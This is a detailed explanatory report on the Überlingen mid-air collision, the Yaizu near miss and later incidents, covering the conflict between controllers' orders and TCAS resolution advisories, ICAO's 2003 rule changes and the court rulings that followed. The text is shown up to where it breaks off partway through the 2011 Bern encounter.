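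The Boeing's captain began descending within about two seconds of the RA. The first officer called out the traffic while returning to his seat, and had his headset on by the time TCAS ordered "Increase descent" at 21:35:10. At 21:35:19, 23 seconds after the RA, both pilots started to report a TCAS descent at the same time, which garbled the beginning of the message. They also used the call sign of another flight they often flew. The BFU accepted that this was their first opportunity to report, because the captain had been flying alone and the controller and the Tupolev's crew had been occupying the frequency.

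The controller did not hear the report. He had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, thought the conflict was over and moved to the other workstation, where the A320's crew was calling him at the same moment. Nobody in the room had heard the audible conflict alert, which sounded once, at 21:35:00.

The TCAS computer recovered from the Tupolev had stored data on both aircraft. The altitudes are recorded in steps of 128 feet, and the vertical speeds lag slightly behind the real ones.

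| Time | Tupolev (RA: climb) | Boeing (RA: descend) | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:56 | 35,968 feet, almost level | 35,968 feet, level | 7.1 nautical miles |
| 21:35:04 | 35,840 feet, descending at 1,072 feet per minute | 35,968 feet, descending at 377 | 5.5 nautical miles |
| 21:35:10 | 35,712 feet, descending at 1,871 | 35,840 feet, descending at 1,462 | 4.3 nautical miles |
| 21:35:18 | 35,456 feet, descending at 2,347 | 35,456 feet, descending at 2,640 | 2.7 nautical miles |
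| 21:35:25 | 35,200 feet, descending at 1,920 | 35,200 feet, descending at 2,370 | 1.4 nautical miles |
| 21:35:31 | 34,944 feet, descending at 1,841 | 34,944 feet, descending at 2,392 | 0.2 nautical miles |

The Tupolev's descent rate increased sooner, so by 21:35:10 the aircraft was slightly below the Boeing. When the Boeing's crew followed the "Increase descent" instruction, they closed that gap. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS issued "Increase climb". The copilot again said that the instruction was to climb, but the others did not act on this. Neither TCAS unit reversed its instruction.

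In the last two seconds, the Boeing's captain pushed his control column fully forward and the Tupolev's commander pulled back on his. The Boeing's tail fin hit the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage, and the Tupolev broke up in the air. The Boeing lost about four-fifths of its fin, became uncontrollable and crashed into a forest 7 kilometres away.

Either the TCAS RAs or the controller's order would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the encounter for the BFU and found that the original RAs would have separated the aircraft safely. If the Boeing had held its initial rate of descent and the Tupolev had climbed as the designers assumed, the vertical gap would have been nearly 1,400 feet. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would also have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev was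 about 1,100 feet below FL360 when the aircraft collided, so the Boeing would have passed well above it by staying level.

### Why descending made sense to the Tupolev's crew

The crew had been watching an aircraft at their own level for more than a minute and a half when the controller called. He mentioned crossing traffic and told them to hurry, so he appeared to have seen the same problem and decided how to solve it. The BFU thought they took his order as a way to avoid an imminent collision, not as an ordinary change of level. By the time TCAS issued its "climb" advisory, the commander was already carrying out the instructor's order. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

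The controller's next message supported their choice. It repeated the order and placed the traffic at FL360, above them, so a climb would have seemed to take them towards it. The navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, but he spoke while the controller was transmitting. The crew could not tell by looking out whether the Boeing was above or below them. It was a moonless night, the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, and the Boeing's strobe lights were visible but gave no reliable indication of its height.

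Descending also matched a rule the crew would have known from home. Russia had notified other countries that its right-of-way rules differed from ICAO's. Under the Russian rule, a pilot who saw another aircraft at the same level was to descend if it was on the left and climb if it was on the right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. But German rules applied over Überlingen, and the BFU gave right of way no practical significance in the accident, so the Russian rule can only be a possible reason the crew found a descent natural.

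The written guidance was contradictory. The BFU compared the documents behind each crew's training.

| Document | Which instruction comes first | Manoeuvring against an RA |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev operations manual | Lookout and controllers' instructions are the "most important tool"; TCAS is an additional instrument | Prohibited |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but crews must follow an RA that conflicts with a clearance | Crews must not modify the response |
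| DHL operations manual | Begin the RA manoeuvre immediately, unless the traffic is positively identified and clearly no threat | Never |
| Boeing training manual | Follow the RA unless it is unsafe or the crew can see a safer course | "Not recommended" |

The manufacturer published its guide in English and Russian, and the Tupolev crew's training centre used it. The manufacturer could have used "backup" to mean a last defence that takes over when the controller has failed, but a pilot could equally read it as something to use when there is no controller. One passage in the Tupolev manual encouraged the second reading by describing TCAS as a help in avoiding collisions when the crew had no contact with air traffic control. The manual's table of responses to RAs was headed "Recommendation to the crew".

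The FAA's summary states that both crews followed their own procedures and that the difference between those procedures led to the accident. This is correct for the Boeing's crew but only half correct for the Tupolev's. The Tupolev crew's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, but it also forbade manoeuvres against an RA, such as the one the crew made. Neither the manual nor ICAO's documents explained what to do when the controller ordered such a manoeuvre.

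Training had not prepared either crew for a controller who contradicted an RA. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in class and in a cockpit on the ground, but their airline had no simulator equipped with it. They had also rarely used it in flight, because Russia did not require it on domestic routes. In the first half of 2002 the commander had made 12 flights abroad with TCAS and the instructor four, and according to the airline neither had ever received a real alert. The Boeing's pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, but their exercises never included a controller who contradicted one, and neither did the training of the Japanese captain at Yaizu.

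The BFU offered three possible reasons for the instructor's decision. He may have expected the controller to solve the conflict, doubted that an RA entitled him to leave a clearance, or not known that TCAS would normally give the other aircraft the opposite order. The investigators could not tell which applied, or whether all did.

### Rank in a cockpit of five

The Tupolev's crew structure was unusual. Bashkirian Airlines classed Barcelona as an airport in mountainous terrain, so its pilots had to fly there twice with an instructor. This was the commander's second such flight. He was 52 and had flown about 12,000 hours. The instructor was 40 and had flown 8,500 hours, but he was the airline's chief pilot. The airline's documents listed the commander as in charge, while the aviation ministry's listed the instructor. The BFU considered the instructor to be in charge.

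The instructor took the right-hand seat, where the copilot would normally have sat. The copilot moved to a seat behind the commander and had no official duties. On an ordinary flight, he would have been second in rank and monitored the commander's flying from a front seat. He was the only one who spoke up for following the RA, but he had no defined authority to insist on it.

The instructor committed the crew to the descent without consulting them. The BFU described a steep authority gradient at that point, meaning a large difference in standing that can make junior crew members reluctant to challenge a senior one. It thought the copilot probably understood TCAS well and favoured the climb, but did not speak assertively enough to make the instructor reconsider. Training in crew resource management teaches crews to share information and question decisions. Only the commander and the instructor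 had received it, and the instructor was also qualified to teach it.

How much the hierarchy mattered is uncertain, because the BFU could not determine in detail how the instructor's presence had affected the crew. The copilot had seven seconds between the RA and the controller's second order to change the mind of a man who had already acted. A more equal crew might have used that time better, but pilots who know in advance that an RA takes priority do not need to discuss it.

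### The crew that obeyed

The Boeing's captain did what his manual required, even though he was alone at the controls. According to the FAA, DHL had based the manual on an American advisory circular that the investigators considered unambiguous. The BFU judged that the crew had reacted correctly and followed procedures as well as the circumstances allowed.

In a dissenting statement printed in the appendices, the Russian authorities argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend and had a real chance of avoiding the collision. But the first officer was not wearing his headset during the first order and, according to the BFU, probably missed the critical calls. The captain heard the RA during the last second of that order and turned his attention to flying it. Even if he had realised that the Tupolev was also descending, he would have had to stop following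 his own RA to act on this, and the Tupolev's crew might still have changed their minds and climbed.

Russia also argued that the Tupolev's crew could no longer have followed their RA by the time the controller reported traffic above them at FL360. The instructor had decided to descend about 15 seconds before that false report, so it helps to explain only why the crew kept descending.

### The causes and the recommendations

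The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control did not notice the developing conflict in time and could no longer ensure the required separation when it ordered the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed that order and continued to descend, contrary to their RA.

The investigation also identified three systemic causes. First, the aviation system had not sufficiently integrated TCAS. The rules and instructions from ICAO, national authorities, operators and the TCAS manufacturer were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". Second, Skyguide's management and quality assurance had not ensured that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night. Third, they had for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

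Switzerland wanted the BFU to add a third immediate cause, because the Tupolev had descended through its assigned FL350 at about 1,900 feet per minute. This is accurate but explains little, because levelling off at FL350 would have put the Tupolev only about 110 feet higher when the two flight paths crossed. The aircraft might then have missed each other, but by luck rather than because of the controller's instructions or TCAS.

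Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, objected by contrast that the findings could make individuals look at fault for failing to cope, when their organisations had put them in a situation without the support or training to handle it. It singled out the finding that the controllers had not read their instructions, and asked why managers who knew about the night's work had not briefed them or kept both at their posts.

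The BFU issued 19 safety recommendations. It sent the first to ICAO on 1 October 2002, asking that pilots be required to follow RAs whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after them. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. In May 2004 the BFU asked for uniform rules that explicitly banned manoeuvring against an RA. It also wanted TCAS to send RAs to controllers automatically.

The BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, plus another for approaches to Friedrichshafen, and adopt a maintenance procedure that made clear how the work would affect operations. It also recommended that the system show when conflict alerts are unavailable, that the audible alert keep sounding until a controller acknowledges it, and that incoming calls go to the backup telephones automatically if the main ones fail. The BFU asked Russia to train crews on TCAS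 with simulators or interactive computer programs, and asked the FAA to ensure that the manufacturer rewrote its guide.

### What Johnson found missing

EUROCONTROL commissioned Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow, to re-examine the evidence. In his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), he extended the BFU's timeline back to the start of the controllers' shift and charted the events and the conditions that made them more likely. He asked whether the accident could have happened without each event and condition. He also checked which of the BFU's causes each of its 19 recommendations addressed.

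Most of the recommendations matched the stated causes. Some concerned difficulties in the investigation itself, such as the lack of a recording of background sound at the controller's desk. But Johnson found two important recommendations, on planning maintenance and on backup telephones, that matched none of the stated causes. The BFU's evidence supported both, and he took the mismatch as a sign that the BFU had not traced the maintenance work far enough back.

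Johnson thought the missing cause was the lack of a proper risk assessment before the upgrade began. Such an assessment would have had to consider the combined effect of the losses. A controller could work without automatic flight labels, a visual alert or a telephone if only one was missing, but that night the controller lost all three while working alone. Staffing was therefore only part of the problem. Johnson warned that a fixed minimum could still be too low for an unusual night, while too many people on a quiet night might become bored and inattentive. He wanted staffing to match the heaviest workload that planners could plausibly expect.

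The BFU's findings record that Skyguide's safety department did not know about the maintenance work and that no risk assessment took place, so Johnson was wrong to write that the BFU never explicitly considered the failure to assess the risks. His criticism is strongest when applied to the BFU's list of causes, which omits that failure. The BFU's recommendation on maintenance did not mention risk assessment either. Johnson acknowledged that his argument was counterfactual, since no experiment could show that an assessment would have uncovered the danger.

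Johnson made eight additional recommendations. One was to establish how the controller had noticed the conflict. The controller gave his order only seven seconds after the TAs. Johnson thought this too close to be a coincidence and suggested that the controller might have overheard something on the radio. The transcript contains no report of a TA from either crew, so the controller may simply have looked at the radar at that moment. Johnson also asked for radio procedures that would keep the frequency clear until every crew involved had confirmed its response to TCAS. The controller's repeated order and incorrect traffic information had occupied the frequency just when the Boeing's captain might have reported his descent.

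### Disobedience or contradiction

The accident was avoidable despite the contradictions in the rules. The Tupolev's crew disobeyed a TCAS instruction to climb, and the aircraft would have passed safely if they had followed it. Their manual prohibited the manoeuvre they flew, and one man in the cockpit identified the right response within three seconds.

The crew had two urgent orders from sources they had reason to trust, and they followed the controller's, which came first, came from a person, and ranked higher in their manual. Disobedience is therefore a poor explanation. The captain at Yaizu had made the same choice, in another country and with a different airline, after practising RAs in a simulator. Western pilots told the magazine *Flight International* in 2002 that they would probably have obeyed the controller too. Such statements are weaker evidence than recorded behaviour, but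 here they agree with what the two crews did.

The contradictory system explains more, but only if "system" covers more than the wording of manuals. Nobody knows whether the instructor thought of his manual in those few seconds, but he was certainly dealing with a controller who could not see the RA and whose order arrived seven seconds before it. Clearer rules would have helped only if he had practised them until he could abandon a manoeuvre he had just begun. The order came late from a control room where managers had left one man to work without the alert and the telephone line that could have warned him earlier.

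## Who must be obeyed and who is responsible: rules and court rulings

The crews at Yaizu and Überlingen had to choose between a controller and TCAS, and officials disagreed afterwards about which they should have followed. In July 2002 the German broadcaster DW reported that European officials thought international rules required pilots to follow TCAS and ignore any controller who contradicted it. Russian officials said their pilots were expected to consider both and decide for themselves.

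ICAO had already told governments in August 1997 that a pilot who gets conflicting instructions from a controller and an RA should follow the RA, but it did so in a list of training objectives, where few pilots would have looked. It repeated the point on 30 August 2002 in a letter to governments, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*. ICAO asked them to make sure urgently that their own documents and their airlines' manuals included instructions to follow RAs and never to manoeuvre against them. ICAO's own operating procedures for pilots still contained neither instruction.

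### What ICAO changed in 2003

The Japanese report on Yaizu prompted ICAO to review those procedures, as ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains. Most of the governments ICAO consulted supported a change. It approved new procedures in 2003, and from 27 November that year it also required airlines' operations manuals to cover collision avoidance and the training for it. The BFU's Überlingen report reproduces the old wording, and ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* contains the new wording.

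| Subject | Old procedures | New procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | To "assist pilots in the operation of aircraft" | Pilots "shall" use it to avoid collisions |
| Response to an RA | Search for the traffic, and change the flight path no more than the RA requires | Follow the RA immediately, unless doing so would jeopardise the aeroplane's safety |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | Not mentioned | Follow the RA |
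| Manoeuvre opposite to the RA | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Report to the controller | As soon as practicable | As soon as workload permits, and again when returning to the clearance |
| Afterwards | Return promptly to the controller's instruction | The same |
| Captain's authority | "Best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict | The same, and also to avert a potential collision |

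A crew can break the ban on opposite manoeuvres by doing nothing. In a note to the rule, ICAO warns that a "lack of manoeuvres" may also leave an aircraft moving opposite to its RA. For example, a crew already descending when TCAS orders a climb will fly against the order by continuing to descend. The 1997 training objectives were weaker on this point, because they only instructed a crew that chose not to follow an RA to avoid changing its vertical speed in the wrong direction.

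ICAO's air traffic procedures covered the controller's duties before the accidents. After a crew reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path but should pass on information about other traffic. The controller becomes responsible for separation again when the crew reports that it is back on its clearance and the controller acknowledges this, or when the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance and accepts a new one. Until a crew reports an RA, controllers have to follow ICAO's instruction to give aircraft with TCAS the same service as aircraft without it, and not to rely on the system to prevent collisions.

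### When a crew may refuse

ICAO gives three warnings priority over an RA: stall, ground proximity and windshear. Windshear is a sudden change of wind that can make an aircraft lose height or speed. The equipment applies part of this ranking automatically. During a ground proximity or windshear warning, TCAS stops its voice alerts and switches to a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

The general exception, for an RA that would jeopardise the aeroplane, is less precise and could seem to cover a fear of stalling like the Yaizu captain's. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL addressed this after Überlingen by telling crews who get a climb order near their maximum altitude to "climb at least a little" and not to descend. ICAO's wording supports that advice, since the exception applies to the duty to follow an RA and not to the ban on manoeuvring against one. A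 captain who cannot safely climb as ordered may therefore climb more slowly or stay level, but the exception does not permit a descent.

However, the clause on the captain's authority provides that nothing in the procedures for using ACAS shall prevent captains from exercising their best judgement, so on paper it takes precedence over the ban too. Before 2003, captains who followed their own judgement over an RA did not break any of ICAO's operating procedures. Now they depart from an explicit instruction and need a reason they can defend afterwards. ICAO's 1997 objectives had also told airlines to specify when a crew need not follow an RA, rather than leave this to the crew's discretion.

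### The rules in force today

ICAO has since moved its ACAS procedures to another volume of the same document, which the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* cites. The main instructions remain. Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, for example, publishes them with nearly the same wording and the same three overriding warnings.

In the European Union, rule SERA.11014 requires pilots to follow an RA immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft's safety. They must also keep TCAS in the mode that produces RAs, except when an abnormal procedure or limited aircraft performance calls for traffic advisories only. The United Kingdom has kept the rule, and its text is in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

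European regulators have been particularly strict about crews who can see the other aircraft. However, Germany's published guidance in 2000 forbade opposite manoeuvres but let pilots disregard an RA if they had identified the traffic by eye and decided that no change of path was needed. In *ACAS II* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned that some aircraft manuals could still be read as allowing this. It asked manufacturers and operators to remove the permission, because the aircraft the crew can see may not be the one that caused the RA. It added that the rule applies in every class of airspace and in any visibility.

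The United States gives pilots more discretion. Federal regulations allow a pilot to depart from a clearance in response to an RA, and an advisory circular explains how to respond. In the October 2001 version, the FAA told pilots to follow an RA unless doing so would jeopardise the flight or they could assure separation after "definitive visual acquisition" of the aircraft causing it. A crew that did not respond became responsible for staying clear. The FAA kept an exception for traffic in sight when it revised the circular in 2011. An American crew that can see the other aircraft may therefore be allowed not to follow an RA when a crew in European airspace would have to.

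Guidance on reporting RAs has narrowed. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, which the airlines' trade association produced with EUROCONTROL, asks crews to report only RAs that require them to depart from their clearance. Crews need not report an RA that only confirms what the aircraft is already doing.

### Should the rule be nearly absolute?

The main argument for a strict rule is that coordinated RAs work only if both crews follow them, and a rule that everyone obeys lets each crew rely on the other without asking. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS/TCAS*, a safety letter from November 2002, estimated that the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have the system and both pilots follow their RAs.

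The other argument is that the aircraft get closer while a crew questions the controller, who usually knows less about the RA than the crew does.

Russia was not satisfied with this and in August 2003 submitted a paper, *Controller/Pilot Interaction in Solving the Problem of Conflict Resolution*, to an ICAO conference. The paper pointed out that controllers near airports may legitimately bring aircraft almost close enough to trigger TCAS, so contradictory orders would continue. A precedence rule determines which order pilots should follow but does not make contradictory orders less frequent. The paper also warned that a spurious RA could make a crew leave a safe path and create a conflict. Russia wanted ICAO to define the role of each safety system and how they should work together.

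A TCAS RA may also direct a crew towards the other aircraft if that aircraft's transponder reports a wrong altitude. Obeying the controller instead would seldom help, because the altitude on a controller's radar display normally comes from the same transponder.

A third aircraft complicates matters. According to ICAO's training objectives, TCAS considers only the aircraft it has classified as threats, so an RA against one aircraft may take a crew towards another. If that other aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS modifies the RA to avoid both. A controller may know about the other aircraft before TCAS takes it into account, and so has good reason to pass on traffic information. But this does not justify the crew manoeuvring opposite to the RA, because the aircraft that triggered it is closer in time.

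The American and European positions differ most on traffic that crews can see. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, crews may watch each other throughout and still get RAs. ICAO's objectives partly addressed this by letting crews select traffic advisories only, where their airline's guidance allowed it, for runways less than 1,200 feet apart. A crew that does this decides before there is an alert, and the other aircraft's TCAS can still issue an RA in either direction. The case for relying on sight is much weaker at cruising height, as Yaizu showed.

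These objections show that an RA can be wrong, but disobeying one is justified only if the crew can tell that it is wrong within seconds and more reliably than TCAS can. A stall or terrain warning meets that test because it concerns a danger that TCAS does not assess. A controller's contrary instruction meets it only if the controller knows about the RA and the other crew's response.

### The controllers' trial in Tokyo

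The rule defines what pilots must do, but not who is responsible for the result when they disobey it. Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee controller and his supervisor with professional negligence causing injury. They did not prosecute the 747's captain, for lack of evidence, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The regulator had already reprimanded the trainee and cut the supervisor's pay by 10 per cent.

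On 20 March 2006 the Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers. Prosecutors had sought a year in prison for the trainee and 18 months for the supervisor (The Japan Times, *Controllers acquitted in 01 near miss*, 2006). In *The Japan Airlines Near Miss and Criminal Justice* (2012), the legal scholar Hiroyasu Suzuki compared the reasoning of the three courts that heard the case.

The District Court held that breaking an air traffic control rule is not automatically criminal negligence. The instruction also had to be actually dangerous, and the judges thought it was not. If the 747 had descended as told and the DC-10 had stayed level, they would have passed 1,000 feet apart. That was half the distance required at that height. But 1,000 feet was already the standard at lower levels and over the ocean, and Japan adopted it for higher levels in 2005. Three captains testified that they would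 not feel in danger at that distance. The judges also found that controllers were not expected to predict RAs, and that the captain should in principle have followed his RA.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the verdict on 11 April 2008, sentencing the trainee to a year in prison and the supervisor to 18 months, both suspended for three years. The court said it was unrealistic to expect the DC-10 to continue flying level in such an emergency. When the trainee finished speaking, the aircraft were 8.8 nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically, so an RA could come at any moment. The judges reasoned that the right instruction would have been to send the DC-10 down, and that an RA would normally agree with the right instruction. They concluded that the controllers could have foreseen that TCAS would tell the DC-10 to descend. They also found that the controllers, having told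 the 747's captain to descend, had no firm grounds for trusting him to follow a climb RA.

A Japanese air safety council criticized this reasoning within days. In its *View on the Near-Miss Appeal Ruling* (2008), it argued that no expert could accept that controllers can predict an RA when pilots cannot. It also disputed the idea that RAs normally agree with correct instructions. TCAS works independently of air traffic control, it said, which is why pilots needed a precedence rule. The council was right that the High Court's inference would be unsafe as a general rule, but the inference was reasonable for these two aircraft because the 747 was climbing through the DC-10's cruising level and a descent was the more likely outcome for the DC-10.

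### Did the captain break the chain?

The controllers appealed, arguing that the captain's decision to descend against his RA was so abnormal that it broke the causal link between their mistake and the injuries. On 26 October 2010 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected this argument by four votes to one.

The majority asked whether the incident resulted from the danger created by the mistaken instruction. It held that telling the 747 to descend was highly dangerous because TCAS was likely to direct the DC-10 to descend at the same time. It also held that the captain's decision to follow the instruction did not break the causal link, because the decision was not abnormal. No rule specified whether the RA or the controller took priority, and the instruction had strongly influenced him. The court also listed his other reasons, including that he did not know whether the DC-10 had a working TCAS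 and so did not assume that it would descend. Suzuki notes that every Japan Airlines aircraft type had the system.

The majority found that the controllers could have foreseen that both aircraft might descend and that the pilots might have to manoeuvre violently, because they had seen the conflict alert, understood roughly how TCAS worked and knew that large airliners carried it. It accepted that the controllers should not bear all the responsibility, because there was no precedence rule and the captain had poor information about his aircraft, but held that this did not affect their guilt.

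Justice Ryuko Sakurai dissented on both points. Nothing on the controllers' screens showed an RA, and they learned of the RAs only after the aircraft had passed. Sakurai did not think general knowledge of TCAS let the controllers foresee when an RA would come or what it would be. Even if they could have expected one, they had no reason to expect a captain to disobey it, because doing so is so dangerous.

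On causation, Sakurai emphasised the captain's testimony that he had made the decision to keep descending himself. Sakurai considered the decision objectively wrong and attributed the error to the authorities and the airline, which had not made clear how the 747 would perform in a climb or that pilots should follow an RA over a controller's instruction. Sakurai therefore treated the continued descent as an abnormal intervening event and concluded that the controllers' mistake was not the legal cause of the injuries.

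As Suzuki observed, both sides relied on the absence of the same rule. The majority thought its absence made the captain's choice normal, so that choice did not break the chain of causation. Sakurai thought its absence was a failure by other people that came between the mistake and the injuries. The majority's view of causation is more convincing. The DC-10's captain followed his RA and the 747's captain did not, and the most obvious difference between them was that a controller had just told the 747's captain to descend. Sakurai's argument on foresight is harder to answer. ICAO's procedures kept TCAS out of controllers' planning, yet the court convicted two controllers partly because they should have foreseen what it would do. Being told not to rely on a safety device does not excuse a controller from thinking about it, but the trainee had about twelve seconds between the alert and his instruction.

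The ruling on causation also depended on the rules in force in 2001. A captain who did the same today would be disobeying an explicit instruction, so a defence lawyer could argue more strongly that his choice was abnormal.

The two were the first air traffic controllers to be held criminally responsible for a near collision, according to The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010). Neither went to prison, but both lost their jobs because Japanese law on public servants required their dismissal.

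### Three courts and the Überlingen collision

No court tried the controller on duty in Zurich. In February 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev killed him, and a Swiss court later sent the man to prison. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four and acquitted four. Three managers received suspended 12-month prison sentences, and the fourth person convicted was fined. Skyguide had already accepted the BFU's criticism that it was not running its controller training and safety management properly, as reported in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

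The German case was about which state had to pay. In July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz held Germany liable to Bashkirian Airlines for the collision. Controlling traffic over German territory is a duty of the German state, and the judges found that Germany had never validly transferred it to Switzerland or Skyguide, so Germany was responsible for the Swiss company's mistakes. The government appealed, but the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court ruled on the question.

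Relatives of some of the victims brought a product liability case in Barcelona, the Tupolev's destination, against Honeywell and ACSS, two American companies behind the TCAS equipment. Spanish courts found the companies liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld this in January 2015. TCAS had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense over Überlingen. But according to SKYbrary, the version on both aircraft could not reverse an RA while the two were descending together within 100 feet of each other's altitude. A later version removed this restriction. The BFU listed contradictory guidance from the manufacturer among the causes, but not this feature of the design.

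### Causes and culprits

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the treaty rules on accident investigation, makes prevention the only purpose of an inquiry. An investigator can therefore name as a factor anything whose absence might have prevented the harm. The Japanese Commission listed 11 factors for Yaizu, including an alert system that did not allow for planned turns, the wording of ICAO's procedures and the passengers' unfastened seat belts. To convict, a criminal court has to find that a particular person had a duty, broke it and could have foreseen the result. The court could do nothing about ICAO's procedures, whereas the Commission asked ICAO to rewrite them.

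Suzuki thinks this method leads courts to focus on whoever was closest to the harm and made the most easily understood mistake, such as saying the wrong flight number. As an example of the odd results, he points out that the aircraft would have been safer if the controller had been asleep, because both crews would then presumably have followed their RAs. The Swiss case is a counterexample, since the court convicted managers. But the man who had given the late instruction was dead by then, so the case does not show whom prosecutors would have charged if he had lived.

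Courts can also work from different facts than investigators do. The Supreme Court used the captain's estimate of about 10 metres for the gap between the two Japanese aircraft, rather than the Commission's calculation. The verdict did not depend on the exact distance, but an engineer designing a remedy would need the more accurate figure.

Controllers' and safety organisations condemned the Japanese convictions as contrary to "just culture". ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction* defines just culture as not punishing front-line staff for acts that match their training and experience, unless they are grossly negligent or wilfully break rules. FlightGlobal reported that the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) also argued that using information from an official investigation as evidence in court makes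 people less willing to cooperate with investigators. Suzuki could not establish whether the Tokyo courts had used the Commission's report as evidence.

The presiding judge, Koji Miyakawa, replied to the defence's version of this argument in a concurring opinion. He accepted that the system had not done enough to stop a human error from becoming an accident, but treated this as a matter for sentencing. He did not believe the public would accept immunity for such conduct in exchange for better investigations. Sakurai thought the fear that people would hide mistakes was an important question for the future.

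The two controllers described a more specific harm in a letter to IFATCA's *The Controller* (2006). They wrote that the accident inquiry was delayed because it could not be fully separated from the police inquiry, and that its results came too late to prevent further accidents. Even without a police inquiry, the Commission would have had to report much sooner to make a difference at Überlingen, since ICAO's new procedures took effect only the year after the report.

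## Near-collisions after the rule was made clear

After ICAO's 2003 procedures gave RAs priority, controllers continued to make mistakes that put aircraft on conflicting paths, and some crews still did not follow the resulting RAs. In 2011, near Bern, two pilots responsible for their airline's version of the rule descended despite an RA to climb.

### Another Tupolev under Zurich control

On the morning of 14 February 2005, a Tupolev 154 descended to within 300 feet of the altitude of an Airbus A319 in German airspace controlled from Zurich. A Tupolev 154 and the Zurich control centre had also been involved in the Überlingen collision less than three years earlier. This time, according to the Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1926*, TCAS gave both crews a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory, so neither crew had an instruction to defy.

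Both aircraft were due to land at Zurich. Controllers had cleared the Airbus to FL130 and the Tupolev, on a positioning flight from Warsaw, to FL150. The Tupolev's four crew members had noticed the Airbus on their TCAS display and could see it ahead, slightly to the right and about 2,000 feet below, but they continued down through FL150. The controller's conflict alert went off at 06:59:15 UTC, and four seconds later he told them to stop descending. The Tupolev reached FL133 before climbing back to FL140 on his instruction. Radar showed the aircraft 1.5 nautical miles apart when the height difference was 300 feet, and 1 mile apart when it was 800 feet.

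The Tupolev's commander said the controller had cleared them to FL110 and that one of the crew had read this back. The recording contains no such clearance, for them or for anyone else on the frequency. The investigators could only guess that the crew might have had 110 in mind because of the many ones in the controller's instruction to fly "heading one five zero vectors one four speed two one zero". The Bureau also assumed that the crew had not checked one another properly, but it gave the cause of the continued descent as unknown.

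TCAS came fairly close to issuing an RA. When two aircraft are barely closing horizontally, TCAS estimates how far apart they will be when they reach the same altitude. At this height, it issues a TA if they will reach the same altitude within 45 seconds and the projected distance is 1 nautical mile or less. For an RA, the projected distance must be 0.8 miles or less. The Tupolev was turning left as instructed, and the turn made the flight paths diverge before the projected distance fell to 0.8 miles.

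A rule about RAs could not have helped here, because the crew wrongly believed they had been given a clearance. The controller caught the mistake with a working conflict alert, which the controller on duty during the Überlingen collision did not have on his screen.

### The Germanwings Airbus and the business jet, June 2011

On 10 June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus A319 descending towards Stuttgart met a Hahn Air business jet almost head-on near Bern. The business jet, a Raytheon Premier 1, was climbing out of Zurich for Palma de Mallorca. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* traces the conflict to a slip by a controller in Geneva. He told the Airbus crew to descend to FL250, but in his computer he entered FL280, the level that Geneva and Zurich had agreed for flights to Stuttgart. Relying on that entry, his colleagues let the business jet climb to FL270.

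The Airbus crew told their next controller, in Zurich, that they were descending to FL250. She was expecting FL280 and did not notice the difference. The Airbus's transponder was also transmitting the level its crew had selected. If Geneva's equipment had been able to compare that level with the computer entry, an alarm would have alerted the controllers more than three minutes before the aircraft met.

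In the last minute, each crew received an instruction from a controller that contradicted its RA.

| Time (UTC) | Airbus | Business jet |
|---|---|---|
| 08:36:49 | Zurich controller tells the crew to stop at FL270 | Climbing to FL270 |
| 08:36:57 | RA to keep descending; the crew complies | Still climbing |
| 08:36:59 | 26,906 feet | 26,182 feet; RA to climb; the crew complies |
| 08:37:08 | Descending | Geneva controller tells the crew to descend immediately |
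| 08:37:13 | Descending | 26,650 feet; begins to descend |
| 08:37:25 | RA strengthens to "Increase descent" | Controller says "follow TCAS"; the crew keeps descending |
| 08:37:31 | 25,725 feet; RA reverses to a climb | 25,625 feet; RA now permits the descent |

The Zurich controller chose FL270 by reflex because it was the nearest level to the Airbus, which was passing FL272. She did not know that the business jet's crew had clearance to climb to the same level. The Airbus's copilot switched off the autopilot and began to level off. But eight seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS ordered a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and the crew complied at once.

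The business jet's crew heard "Climb, crossing climb". A crossing RA takes an aircraft through the altitude of the one it is avoiding. The business jet was already climbing and the Airbus descending, and they were about 720 feet apart vertically, with about 34 seconds until they met. They were going to swap altitudes before then, so TCAS instructed the business jet to keep climbing and the Airbus to keep descending. The business jet had to climb only slightly faster than before.

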